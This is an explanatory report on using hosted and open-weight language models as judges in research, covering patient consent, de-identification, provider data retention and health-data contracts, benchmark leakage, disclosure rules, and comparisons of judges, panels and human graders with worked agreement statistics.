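The University of Colorado Colorado Springs advises researchers to tell participants when an AI tool will handle their identifiable information or increase the risk of a data breach. Its *Guidance for Human Subjects Research Using AI* (2026) lists what to explain, including the tool's role, its privacy risks and any use of participants' data to train future models. Sample wording from the University of Wisconsin-La Crosse (2025) warns that nobody can remove individual responses after they are submitted to ChatGPT, and that the responses may be used for training. Training on responses is off by default for business accounts, so the team should adapt the wording to the account it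 will use.

Under the federal rules, a board can waive consent only if, among other conditions, the study poses no more than minimal risk and the researchers couldn't practicably do it without the waiver. Minimal risk means no more than the risks of daily life or routine examinations. This team would struggle to show that asking for consent is impracticable, because it enrolled the patients itself and can probably still contact them.

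If 160 of the 200 agree, the judge should grade only their answers. The other 40 may have asked more sensitive questions, so the team should compare the two groups' topics and message lengths on the hospital's computers and report any difference.

### Identifying details

Patients can be identified by what they write about their lives, even after their names are deleted. For example, a message about a recent miscarriage from the only midwife in a small village could identify her. The model's answer may repeat these details, so the team has to clean the answers as well as the questions. If the texts contain 300 identifying details and a program removes 98% of them, six remain, which could expose up to six patients. Someone at the hospital should therefore read the cleaned texts before they are sent elsewhere.

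The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), a US health privacy law, has its own test for whether information is identifiable. Suppose the team labels each transcript with a code calculated from the patient's record number. According to HHS, the transcripts can count as non-identifiable under the Common Rule if the investigators can't readily work out who the patients are. The same transcripts would still be identifiable under HIPAA's rule on codes because the code comes from information about the patient, a problem the team can avoid by using a random number instead.

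The team could also invent questions on the same topics, run the open model on those and send only the new answers to the judge. No patient's words would leave the hospital, but the test would no longer measure how well the model handles the way patients write.

### Training and retention

Sending a message to a provider discloses it to another organisation even if no employee reads it. The University of California, Irvine tells researchers to treat AI as a third-party vendor and to have an agreement in place (*Artificial Intelligence + Human Research*). At San Diego State University, applicants must name the vendor or API and the type of data they will send (*Using AI in Human Subjects Research*). Since May 2026, the University of Michigan has also asked applicants about AI tools. They may answer "no" if they use AI only for support tasks such as drafting documents, but this exception does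 not cover a judge, because a judge analyses research data.

Three documents set out how long the main providers keep what business customers send: OpenAI's data guide for developers, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*.

| Service | Use for training | Usual retention | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
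| OpenAI API | Only if the customer opts in | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs | Longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm |
| Anthropic API | Only if the customer gives feedback or opts in | Up to 30 days | Flagged content for up to 2 years and its safety scores for up to 7 |
| Most Gemini models on Google Cloud | Only with the customer's permission | Up to 24 hours in a cache | Flagged prompts for up to 90 days, for customers on the standard online terms |

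The exceptions matter for medical research. A patient's question about overdoses or self-harm seems more likely than most to trigger a safety classifier, so a provider might keep the most sensitive messages longest. Google Cloud also allows authorised employees to read flagged prompts.

Feedback is an easy exception to miss. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down sends the company the whole conversation, which it may keep for up to five years and use for training. This could happen when a researcher tries out the judge in a chat window, though not when a script calls the API.

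The retention period also depends on the service and its settings. OpenAI's batch service, which suits large grading runs, keeps files until the customer deletes them. Its Responses API stores replies for at least 30 days unless the script turns storage off. Free accounts can offer much weaker protection. Under the May 2024 version of the Gemini API terms, Google could use prompts from customers on free services to develop its products and have people read them, although customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK had the same protections as paying customers.

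Zero data retention means that the provider doesn't store prompts or replies after processing them. OpenAI offers it to customers it has approved. By default, Anthropic keeps prompts and replies for its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2, for at least 30 days because some misuse is visible only across many requests (*Covered Models*). Eligible businesses can get a temporary exception for internal applications. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced an automated system intended to detect such misuse without retaining customers' content. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that early customers were testing it.

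A hospital that needs zero retention may therefore have to choose a less capable Claude model as its judge. Buying through a cloud platform doesn't necessarily help, because customers who use Claude Fable 5 on Google Cloud have to let Google share the retained data with Anthropic, so both companies receive the messages.

### The 2025 order to preserve OpenAI's records

A court can override a provider's deletion schedule. In May 2025, during the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI, a federal court ordered the company to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted (Duane Morris, *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*). Lightcap (2025) explained in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* that the order covered API customers unless they had zero data retention.

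OpenAI's obligation to keep new data ended on September 26, 2025. Willison notes in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* (2025) that logs already saved under the order remained accessible. In October, according to Lightcap, OpenAI still held some user data from April to September, and only a small legal and security team could access it.

A hospital team that used the ordinary API in June 2025 and promised patients deletion within 30 days might have broken that promise without knowing it. A consent form should say that the provider normally deletes data within 30 days but may keep them longer for legal or safety reasons. The order didn't affect customers with zero retention, because OpenAI had no stored prompts or replies to preserve.

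### Location and health-data contracts

A European hospital that sends personal data to the United States needs a legal basis for the transfer, such as standard contractual clauses approved by the European Commission. Keeping the data in Europe is simpler. OpenAI can store and process approved customers' requests there, at a 10% surcharge on eligible models released since March 5, 2026. In the UK it offers only storage, so it may process a British hospital's messages elsewhere.

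These regional limits don't cover what OpenAI calls system data, which includes the schema that sets the structure of the model's reply, so the team should keep patients' details out of the schema.

A US hospital also needs a business associate agreement, the contract HIPAA requires before a vendor handles protected health information on the hospital's behalf. OpenAI's services agreement bans such information unless the customer has signed a healthcare addendum. OpenAI reviews requests case by case, usually within a few business days, and API customers don't need an enterprise contract.

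Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)* allows a customer that has signed the agreement to send patient data to Claude through either a HIPAA-ready API account or an ordinary account with zero retention. The agreement doesn't cover ordinary accounts with standard retention, Anthropic's batch service, or Claude bought through another company's cloud.

A signed agreement doesn't replace the patients' permission, and the hospital can still refuse. In April 2026, UCI told researchers that its health system prohibited entering patient data into any language model.

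Using the hosted judge is defensible in this case if the patients agree to it, someone has checked the cleaned texts, and the right contract covers the account. If the patients were promised in the consent form that their messages would stay in the hospital, and the team can't ask them again, it should grade the answers on the hospital's own computers.

### Confidential test questions

Test questions can be confidential even when they contain no personal data. A benchmark loses its value if developers train on it, because their models can then recall the answers instead of working them out. Anyone who tests a commercial model has to send it the questions, and reference-guided grading also sends the company the official answers. That company may later release a model that researchers test on the same benchmark.

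*Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu et al., 2024) reviewed 255 papers that used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and estimated that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks to OpenAI in the first year after the models' release. Much of the exposure came through the ChatGPT website, whose terms allowed OpenAI to train on conversations. The study did not show that OpenAI had trained on the samples.

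A business account now gives much better protection. OpenAI has not trained on API data by default since March 1, 2023. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid it to train on customers' content and require it to keep that content confidential. But outsiders can't check whether a provider keeps these promises, and the provider still stores a copy of the questions for as long as its retention rules allow.

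The benchmark's owners can test for a leak by randomly choosing half the questions and never sending those answers to a hosted judge. Suppose a later model from the judge's provider gets 82% on the 250 questions whose answers went to the judge and 74% on the other 250. The difference is 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 15. That would be some evidence of a leak, but it wouldn't prove that the leak came through the judge, since the disclosed answers could also have reached the developer by another route.

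Owners can also disclose less, as GDP.pdf does by withholding its source documents from the judge.

### Jobs, access and energy

Some ethical objections concern people who aren't participants. Under the Common Rule, review boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings among the risks they are responsible for weighing. Bioethics Today's *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Clinical Research* reports that some researchers and bioethicists consider this limit too narrow. Researchers can weigh these effects themselves even if the board doesn't.

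One objection is that using a hosted judge takes paid work away from human graders. The university group's 500 comparisons would take people 61 to 87 hours, which at $30 an hour would cost $1,830 to $2,610, compared with a few dollars for the judge. The objection is strong when a laboratory dismisses graders it already employs. It is weaker for a small group that couldn't have paid graders and would realistically have run a smaller study or none. Human grading can also harm the graders, particularly when they have to read violent or abusive answers.

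Cost is a modest barrier to access. If each of GDP.pdf's 6,375 verdicts per candidate needed 2,000 input tokens, the input would cost about $32 with GPT-5.4 or $64 with Claude Opus 4.6 at April 2026 prices, before any charge for replies. Grading dozens of models could exhaust a student's budget. Grants or credits can solve that, but they can't help a researcher whose country is not on a provider's list of supported countries.

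Privacy protection is unequal too. OpenAI and Anthropic decide which customers get zero retention. By default, Google Cloud logs flagged Gemini prompts from customers who accept its online terms, but not from organisations with a negotiated master agreement. A large hospital may therefore be able to protect its patients' privacy better than a small clinic that sends the same messages to the same judge.

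The energy objection is weak for a single study. Google estimated in August 2025 that a median text prompt in its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours. At that rate, 500 verdicts would use 0.12 kilowatt-hours. Even if long prompts and reasoning made each verdict use ten times as much energy, the total would be 1.2 kilowatt-hours, less than a 30-watt laptop would use while a person graded the same answers for 61 hours. These figures leave out the energy used to train the judge. The objection is stronger when a developer uses millions of verdicts as a reward signal.

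### Whether breaching the terms is research misconduct

US federal policy defines research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. A group that breaches a competing-use clause but reports its methods and results honestly has done none of these. Knowingly presenting a model's verdicts as human grades, however, would be falsification. Ohio State University's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Research Guidelines* follows this distinction, sending credible allegations of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism involving AI tools to the university's misconduct process.

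Other countries define research misconduct more broadly. The UK's Concordat to Support Research Integrity includes failures to meet legal, ethical and professional obligations, so a British university could more easily investigate a deliberate breach of contract. Even there, a disputed reading of "compete" is much less serious than sending patients' messages without permission.

Because a research group accepted the provider's terms, breaching them can be wrong even if it isn't misconduct. But a provider might use its terms to block research that the public needs, such as an independent test of the provider's product. Researchers who decide to breach a term for that reason should get legal advice first and disclose the breach when a publisher asks about it.

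### What authors have to disclose

Major conferences and journals cover model judges mostly through general rules on AI use. On the 2025 NeurIPS checklist, authors had to state whether their paper described any language model that was an "important, original, or non-standard component" of its core methods. Authors could argue that a GPT judge is now standard, but the checklist's questions on reproducibility are harder to avoid. They cover whether the paper gives enough detail to reproduce the main results and, for closed models, whether other researchers have some way to reproduce or verify them.

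For its 2026 conference, ICLR required authors to disclose any use of a language model. The Association for Computational Linguistics uses a checklist to ask authors whether they used AI assistants in their research, coding or writing, and where the paper describes that use. Both NeurIPS and the association ask about ethics approval for research with human participants.

Nature Portfolio journals ask authors to document their use of language models, except for copy editing, in the methods section. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, asks authors to describe in that section any AI they used for data collection or analysis. Both rules apply to a hosted model used as a judge.

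These policies let authors decide how much detail to give. A reader needs the exact model version, prompt, settings and grading dates to assess the result, though an editor might accept "GPT-5 graded the answers." For the hospital study, the paper should also state what the patients agreed to, which provider received their messages and how long it could keep them.

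## Open-weight judges, panels and human graders as substitutes

A hospital that can't send patients' messages to a provider can still use a model as a judge by running an open-weight one on its own computers. The university group could grade its 500 prompts the same way. No provider could then close its account or retire its judge, and no competing-use clause would apply. But the verdicts may be less accurate, depending on the judge and the task.

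### What fixed weights guarantee

Researchers can give a general open-weight model, such as gpt-oss or Qwen, the same instructions they would give a commercial judge, or they can use a model trained for grading. Some trained judges write an explanation before the verdict. Others, called reward models, return only a number, so researchers have no explanation to read when a verdict looks wrong.

A group that keeps a copy of the weights can load the same parameters years later. Critics can download them too, rerun all 500 comparisons, or have the same judge grade a third model. The group can also see the probability of every possible verdict, which some commercial models no longer reveal. Wang and colleagues used these probabilities to reduce the conflicts they had found between scores and pairwise comparisons. They asked Llama 3.1 70B to score on a finer scale, then averaged the possible scores,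 weighted by their probabilities, which reduced conflicts from 23.3% of cases to 14.9%.

A judge with fixed weights can still give different verdicts, because the software and the graphics chip can change the rounding. Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, describe a program that runs several benchmarks with any judge and records the settings and software versions. They warn that some calculations on Nvidia chips vary anyway, and that scores from different versions of their program probably won't be comparable. Many groups also round the weights to make a model fit on their hardware, which can change close verdicts. A model with 31 billion parameters takes up about 62 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and about 16 at 4 bits. The group should archive the software with the weights, and record the chip and the precision.

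Renting an open-weight model from a hosting company loses some of these advantages. Norman and colleagues ran their open-weight judges through the host Fireworks at temperature 0 and repeated each verdict three to five times on MT-Bench. On a scale where 1 means perfect repeatability, gpt-oss 120B scored 0.947 and Kimi K2.5 0.917, compared with 0.958 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.977 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The host also receives the data, which rules out this option for a hospital that has promised to keep messages in house.

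Like the judges in the essay-scoring study, a self-run judge can be repeatable without being accurate. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) ran two small, older models locally and had each score 300 answers three times. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, but its scores correlated at only 0.275 with the average score from nine human graders.

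The weights also carry their own licence. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, which doesn't restrict what people do with the models' outputs. Meta's licence for Llama 3 forbids using outputs to improve language models outside the Llama family, so a developer who wanted a reward signal for a non-Llama model would still face a contract restriction. Judges trained on commercial models' verdicts raise the separate question of whether their makers were allowed to train them that way. *JudgeLM* (2023) compares its training on GPT-4's judgments to distillation.

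### Judges trained for grading

The early trained judges seemed to match GPT-4, but mainly on tests that resembled their training data. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested four of them on one another's test sets. Prometheus, which was trained to score single answers, beat GPT-4 on Prometheus's own test set. On JudgeLM's test set, it was right only 25% of the time when asked to choose between two answers, and 54% when it scored each answer separately.

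On LLMBar's deliberately tricky pairs, where the worse answer looks more polished, the four judges were right 17% to 47% of the time, depending on the judge and the type of pair. GPT-4 was right 64% to 77% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Changing the prompt to ask about a specific quality, such as factual accuracy, made little difference to the two judges tested this way. Huang and colleagues concluded that training had turned the models into narrow classifiers that no longer followed new instructions well.

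Trained judges have improved since then. In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 76.4% on JudgeBench, a test with objectively correct answers, while the general model Qwen3 32B, four times its size, scored 61.5%. Salesforce's *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) trained judges on 2.5 million examples covering five kinds of grading task, and its 20-billion-parameter model outperformed specialised judges with more than 70 billion parameters. But *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) describes most trained judges as inflexible and names Prometheus 2 as the only fairly flexible one, because it accepts custom criteria.

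The model a trained judge is built on can matter more than the training. Feng and colleagues found that, on pairs of similar answers, Qwen 2.5 7B contradicted itself 81.5% of the time when they swapped the order of the two answers, compared with 52.8% for M-Prometheus 7B, a trained judge of the same size. Qwen3 4B, a newer and smaller model with no special training as a judge, contradicted itself 38.8% of the time. A group should therefore test a current general model before choosing an older specialised one.

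### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose a person and a judge each pass 80 of the same 100 answers, and they agree on 84 of them. Much of that agreement could be chance. Two graders who each passed 80% of answers at random would agree on 68% of them, because both would pass an answer 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both would fail it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time.

Cohen's kappa, the usual chance-corrected measure, gives the share of the possible improvement over chance that the graders achieved:

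kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With 84% observed agreement and 68% expected by chance, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If both graders had passed half the answers, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 84% observed agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68.

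### The comparison of 21 judges

Norman and colleagues' June 2026 study tested 21 models from nine providers as judges, collecting about 541,000 judgments on three benchmarks. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons with human preferences. JudgeBench supplied 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench supplied 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. The table shows eight of the judges, with April 2026 list prices.

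| Judge | Open weights | MT-Bench, raw agreement | MT-Bench, kappa | JudgeBench, kappa | RewardBench, kappa | Price per million input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No | 84.8% | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 | $5.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 84.9% | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 | $2.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Yes | 84.6% | 0.461 | 0.720 | 0.873 | $0.60 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | Yes | 82.8% | 0.430 | 0.715 | 0.834 | $1.00 |
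| gpt-oss 120B | Yes | 83.3% | 0.441 | 0.687 | 0.880 | $0.15 |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 83.6% | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.879 | $2.50 |
| Qwen 3 8B | Yes | 81.0% | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.616 | $0.20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 84.1% | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 | $0.90 |

On MT-Bench, raw agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa (read as a percentage) for every judge. The gap averaged about 39 points there, 24 on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but on MT-Bench chance can explain only part of it. With three roughly equally common labels (A, B and tie), chance agreement is about 33%, so Claude Opus 4.6's 84.8% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.77, not 0.489.

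The rest of the gap probably comes from ties. The raw figure excludes comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. If so, a kappa of 0.489 implies about 66% agreement with ties counted, the same as Zheng and colleagues reported for GPT-4 in 2023. For Opus, ties would then account for about 19 points of the gap and chance for about 17. Anyone quoting an agreement figure of 85% should therefore state how it treats ties and how much agreement to expect by chance.

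The rankings also depended heavily on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to fifth. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 finished in the top four on all three benchmarks. Part of the movement on MT-Bench means little, because all 21 kappas lie between 0.376 and 0.511 and a tiny difference can change a judge's rank by several places. On JudgeBench the kappas range from 0.271 to 0.875, so a judge that predicts human preferences well may still be poor at spotting a wrong answer.

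Open-weight judges did well except on the hardest comparisons. The best of them nearly matched the commercial leaders on RewardBench. On JudgeBench, three beat GPT-5.4, but all trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by at least 0.15. The comparison with GPT-5.4 may be uneven, because the researchers turned off its reasoning and listed no such restriction for gpt-oss or MiniMax M2.7.

### Open-weight judges on other tasks

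When Lushtaku and colleagues compared judges with 2,000 votes from Chatbot Arena (now called LMArena), the open-weight Gemma 4 31B and the commercial Gemini 3.1 Flash both had a kappa of 0.17. Skywork-Critic 70B, a trained judge, had a kappa of 0.08. These figures are low partly because the votes are noisy and the 20 candidates were strong. When the researchers regraded 200 comparisons by hand, their own kappa was 0.2. They didn't test the most capable commercial judges. Open-weight judges aren't always cheaper. Through a hosting service, 1,000 verdicts cost $0.25 with Gemma and $0.47 with Gemini, but $4.07 with the open-weight Qwen 3.5 27B.

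In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave judges a harder task, using generated pairs of long conversations with a single flaw in one conversation of each pair. A judge got credit only if it chose the better conversation, found the flawed turn and named the type of flaw. Several open-weight models ranked above leading commercial ones. In *OSReward* (2026), judges decided whether AI agents had completed tasks on a computer. The best open-weight judges were close behind the best commercial ones, and smaller open models accounted for most of the average gap between open-weight and commercial judges.

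Size matters less when the task is simple. In *ListQA* (2026), which tests factual questions whose answers are lists, Qwen judges with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters gave nearly the same scores as gpt-oss 120B. A commercial judge can also be worse than an open-weight one. In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), judges checked translations from English into a formal logic. Llama 3.3 70B agreed most with people despite doing badly on JudgeBench, with a kappa of 0.59 against 0.44 for GPT-4.1. Newer commercial models were too strict, even with their own translations.

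Open-weight judges can also distort scores by narrowing the gaps between models. *ComplexIF* (2026), a test of how well models follow detailed instructions, found that gpt-oss 120B scored weak models higher and strong models lower than two other judges did. The gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5 4B was 18.7 points under gpt-oss and 25.9 under the other two. The ranking of the 14 models hardly changed, so it was more trustworthy than the size of the gaps.

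The most relevant result for confidential data is from *From Text to Voice* (2026), which tested whether judges could assess an AI agent's use of software tools without an answer key. Qwen3 judges with at least 8 billion parameters agreed with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 80% of the time, and the 32-billion version more than 85%. This suggests that an organisation can keep customer data in house without drastically changing the verdicts. But the commercial judges can also be wrong, so the organisation would still need its own staff to check a sample.

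### Panels of judges

A group that can't decide on one judge can use several and take the majority verdict. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. All three are right in 0.8³ = 51.2% of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single judge.

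Real panels are closer to the second case. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the answer key. To estimate how many independent votes the panel was worth, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

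Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. At that correlation, three judges are worth 1.68 votes, and an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 67.5% for its average member. On a second dataset, the panel was right on 77.7% and its best member on 84.2%. A panel is therefore a safer choice for a research group that doesn't know which judge is best, but a group with enough human grades to identify that judge may do better using it alone.

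Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of the items. Choosing one model from each developer didn't help, because models from rival companies, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, made some of the most similar errors. More complicated voting rules barely helped either. Kohli's main tasks had fixed labels and many debatable items, so errors might be less correlated when judges grade essays. But the panel also did worse than its best member on RewardBench, scoring 92.7% against 95.5%.

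Panels make verdicts slightly more consistent. On pairs of similar answers, Feng and colleagues found that a panel of three strong judges contradicted itself in 24.5% of cases when the order of the answers changed, compared with 25.0% for its best member. Having copies of one model debate the answers usually made contradictions more frequent. Qwen3 4B's rate rose from 38.6% to 65.1%, although debate helped a larger Qwen model on the same kind of pairs.

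A panel's average can also hide how much its members disagree. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), three open-weight judges scored political answers on a five-point scale. Each pair gave the same score only 49% to 63% of the time.

### Automatic checks and human graders

If a program can check an answer, the group doesn't need a judge. A script can compare a candidate's total for the books in the earlier example with $280, or run submitted code against tests. It returns the same result each time, costs almost nothing and sends no data to anyone. Its main weakness is rigidity, so a script that looks for "280" will reject "two hundred and eighty dollars". Tests can also miss bugs. A model can extract the final answer for the script to check.

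Human graders are better when the question is what people prefer, when the work needs expertise that a model judge lacks, or when the model refuses to grade. They cost far more than a model does. Feng and colleagues estimate about $4.20 per human verdict on pairs of similar answers.

People also disagree, especially on close comparisons. Feng and colleagues had different graduate students judge each pair in its two orders. The students' verdicts conflicted for 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones, compared with 7.2% and 25.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This doesn't prove that the model is the better grader, because the students' conflicts include differences between people, while the model was compared only with itself.

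Disagreement between human graders limits how well any judge can score. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), two graduate students rated 100 answers on a five-point scale and gave the same rating to 56. On the other 44, a judge can match at most one of them, so its average agreement with the two can't exceed 56 + 44/2, or 78%. GPT-4.1 matched one student on 80 answers and the other on 62, an average of 71%, which is 7 points below that limit and 29 points below full agreement.

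Graders sometimes disagree because they prioritize different qualities, not because one of them is mistaken. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 model judges compare answers overall and on 87 separate qualities. On one question about home workouts, 19 judges agreed that answer B was more specific, and nearly all found answer A more insightful, yet they split 8 to 11 on which was better overall. Seven people showed a similar pattern on 23 selected cases, with pairs of them agreeing on the separate qualities 92.3% of the time but on the better answer 62.1% of the time.

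A rubric that states which qualities matter most can settle some disagreements between judges before grading starts. Adding more graders won't settle them, because there may be no single right answer. But judges that disagreed overall also agreed less often on factual accuracy (64.2%), where it is often possible to check which judge is wrong.

### A combined design for the 500-prompt study

| Grader | Accuracy | Repeatability | Confidentiality | Contract risk | Cost of 500 comparisons |
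|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial judge | Highest on hard reasoning in the 21-judge study | Provider can change or retire it | Provider receives the data | Competing-use clause | $2.50 to $5 for input |
| Self-run open-weight judge | Close on many tasks, weaker on hard reasoning | Can be exact if the group controls the software and hardware | Data stay in house | Licence on the weights | Hardware and electricity |
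| Mixed panel | Often no better than its best member | Depends on every member | Every outside provider receives the data | Terms of every member | Sum of its members |
| Human graders | Best for human preferences | Low on close pairs | Depends on who grades | None from a model provider | $1,830 to $2,610 at $30 an hour |
| Program | Very high for checkable answers | Exact | Data stay in house | Usually none | Almost nothing |

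The university group can combine three of these graders. It should fix the rubric, the judges and the sample sizes before it sees any verdicts.

A self-run judge grades all 500 pairs in both orders. It should be unrelated to either candidate, and the group should first test it on a few pairs with known human preferences. Its grades provide the main result, Model A's 54%, which other researchers can check by repeating the whole run.

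A commercial judge then regrades a random 150 of the pairs, also in both orders. With Claude Opus 4.6, input for the 300 requests costs about $3 at 2,000 tokens each. Regrading can expose weaknesses in the self-run judge, such as accepting wrong answers to difficult maths questions. If the two judges disagree on 30 pairs, the difference between their win rates for A has a standard error of about 3.7 points, so only a gap of more than about 7 points would be hard to attribute to chance. Huang and colleagues instead sent GPT-4 only the cases where a trained judge was least confident, which matched GPT-4's accuracy at half the cost. A random sample is better here because it shows how often the judges disagree across the whole set.

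*MMLongCite* (2025), a benchmark on long documents with images, used both GPT-5.2 and the open-weight Qwen3.6 27B to grade the same outputs, and checked both judges against human labels on 160 cases. The two judges ranked the candidates almost identically, but Qwen's correctness scores were 4.3 points higher on average. The group should therefore report the two judges' results separately.

People grade 100 of the 150 pairs without seeing the judges' verdicts. Two people grade each pair, which takes 24 to 35 hours in total at the speeds Feng and colleagues measured and costs $730 to $1,040 at $30 an hour. A third person decides the pairs on which they disagree. The sample shows how often each judge agrees with the human graders and how often those graders agree with each other. It can also be used as an anchor set for correcting the judge's result.

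The human sample is too small to show which of two close models is better. Suppose people prefer A in 52 of the 100 pairs, the self-run judge prefers A in 56, and they agree on 76. The human verdicts alone give an estimate of 52% for A, with a standard error of 5.0 points. Using the PPI++ method to combine them with all 500 of the judge's verdicts gives 51%, with a standard error of 4.4 points. Having people grade about 28 more pairs would reduce the error by the same amount. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that if the judge is no more capable than the candidate, no correction can reduce the number of human grades needed by more than half.

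The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 42% to 60%. The group could report that its judge picks A slightly more often, but not that people do. If people graded all 500 pairs, the standard error would only fall to 2.2 points, so settling a difference this small requires more prompts as well as more graders.
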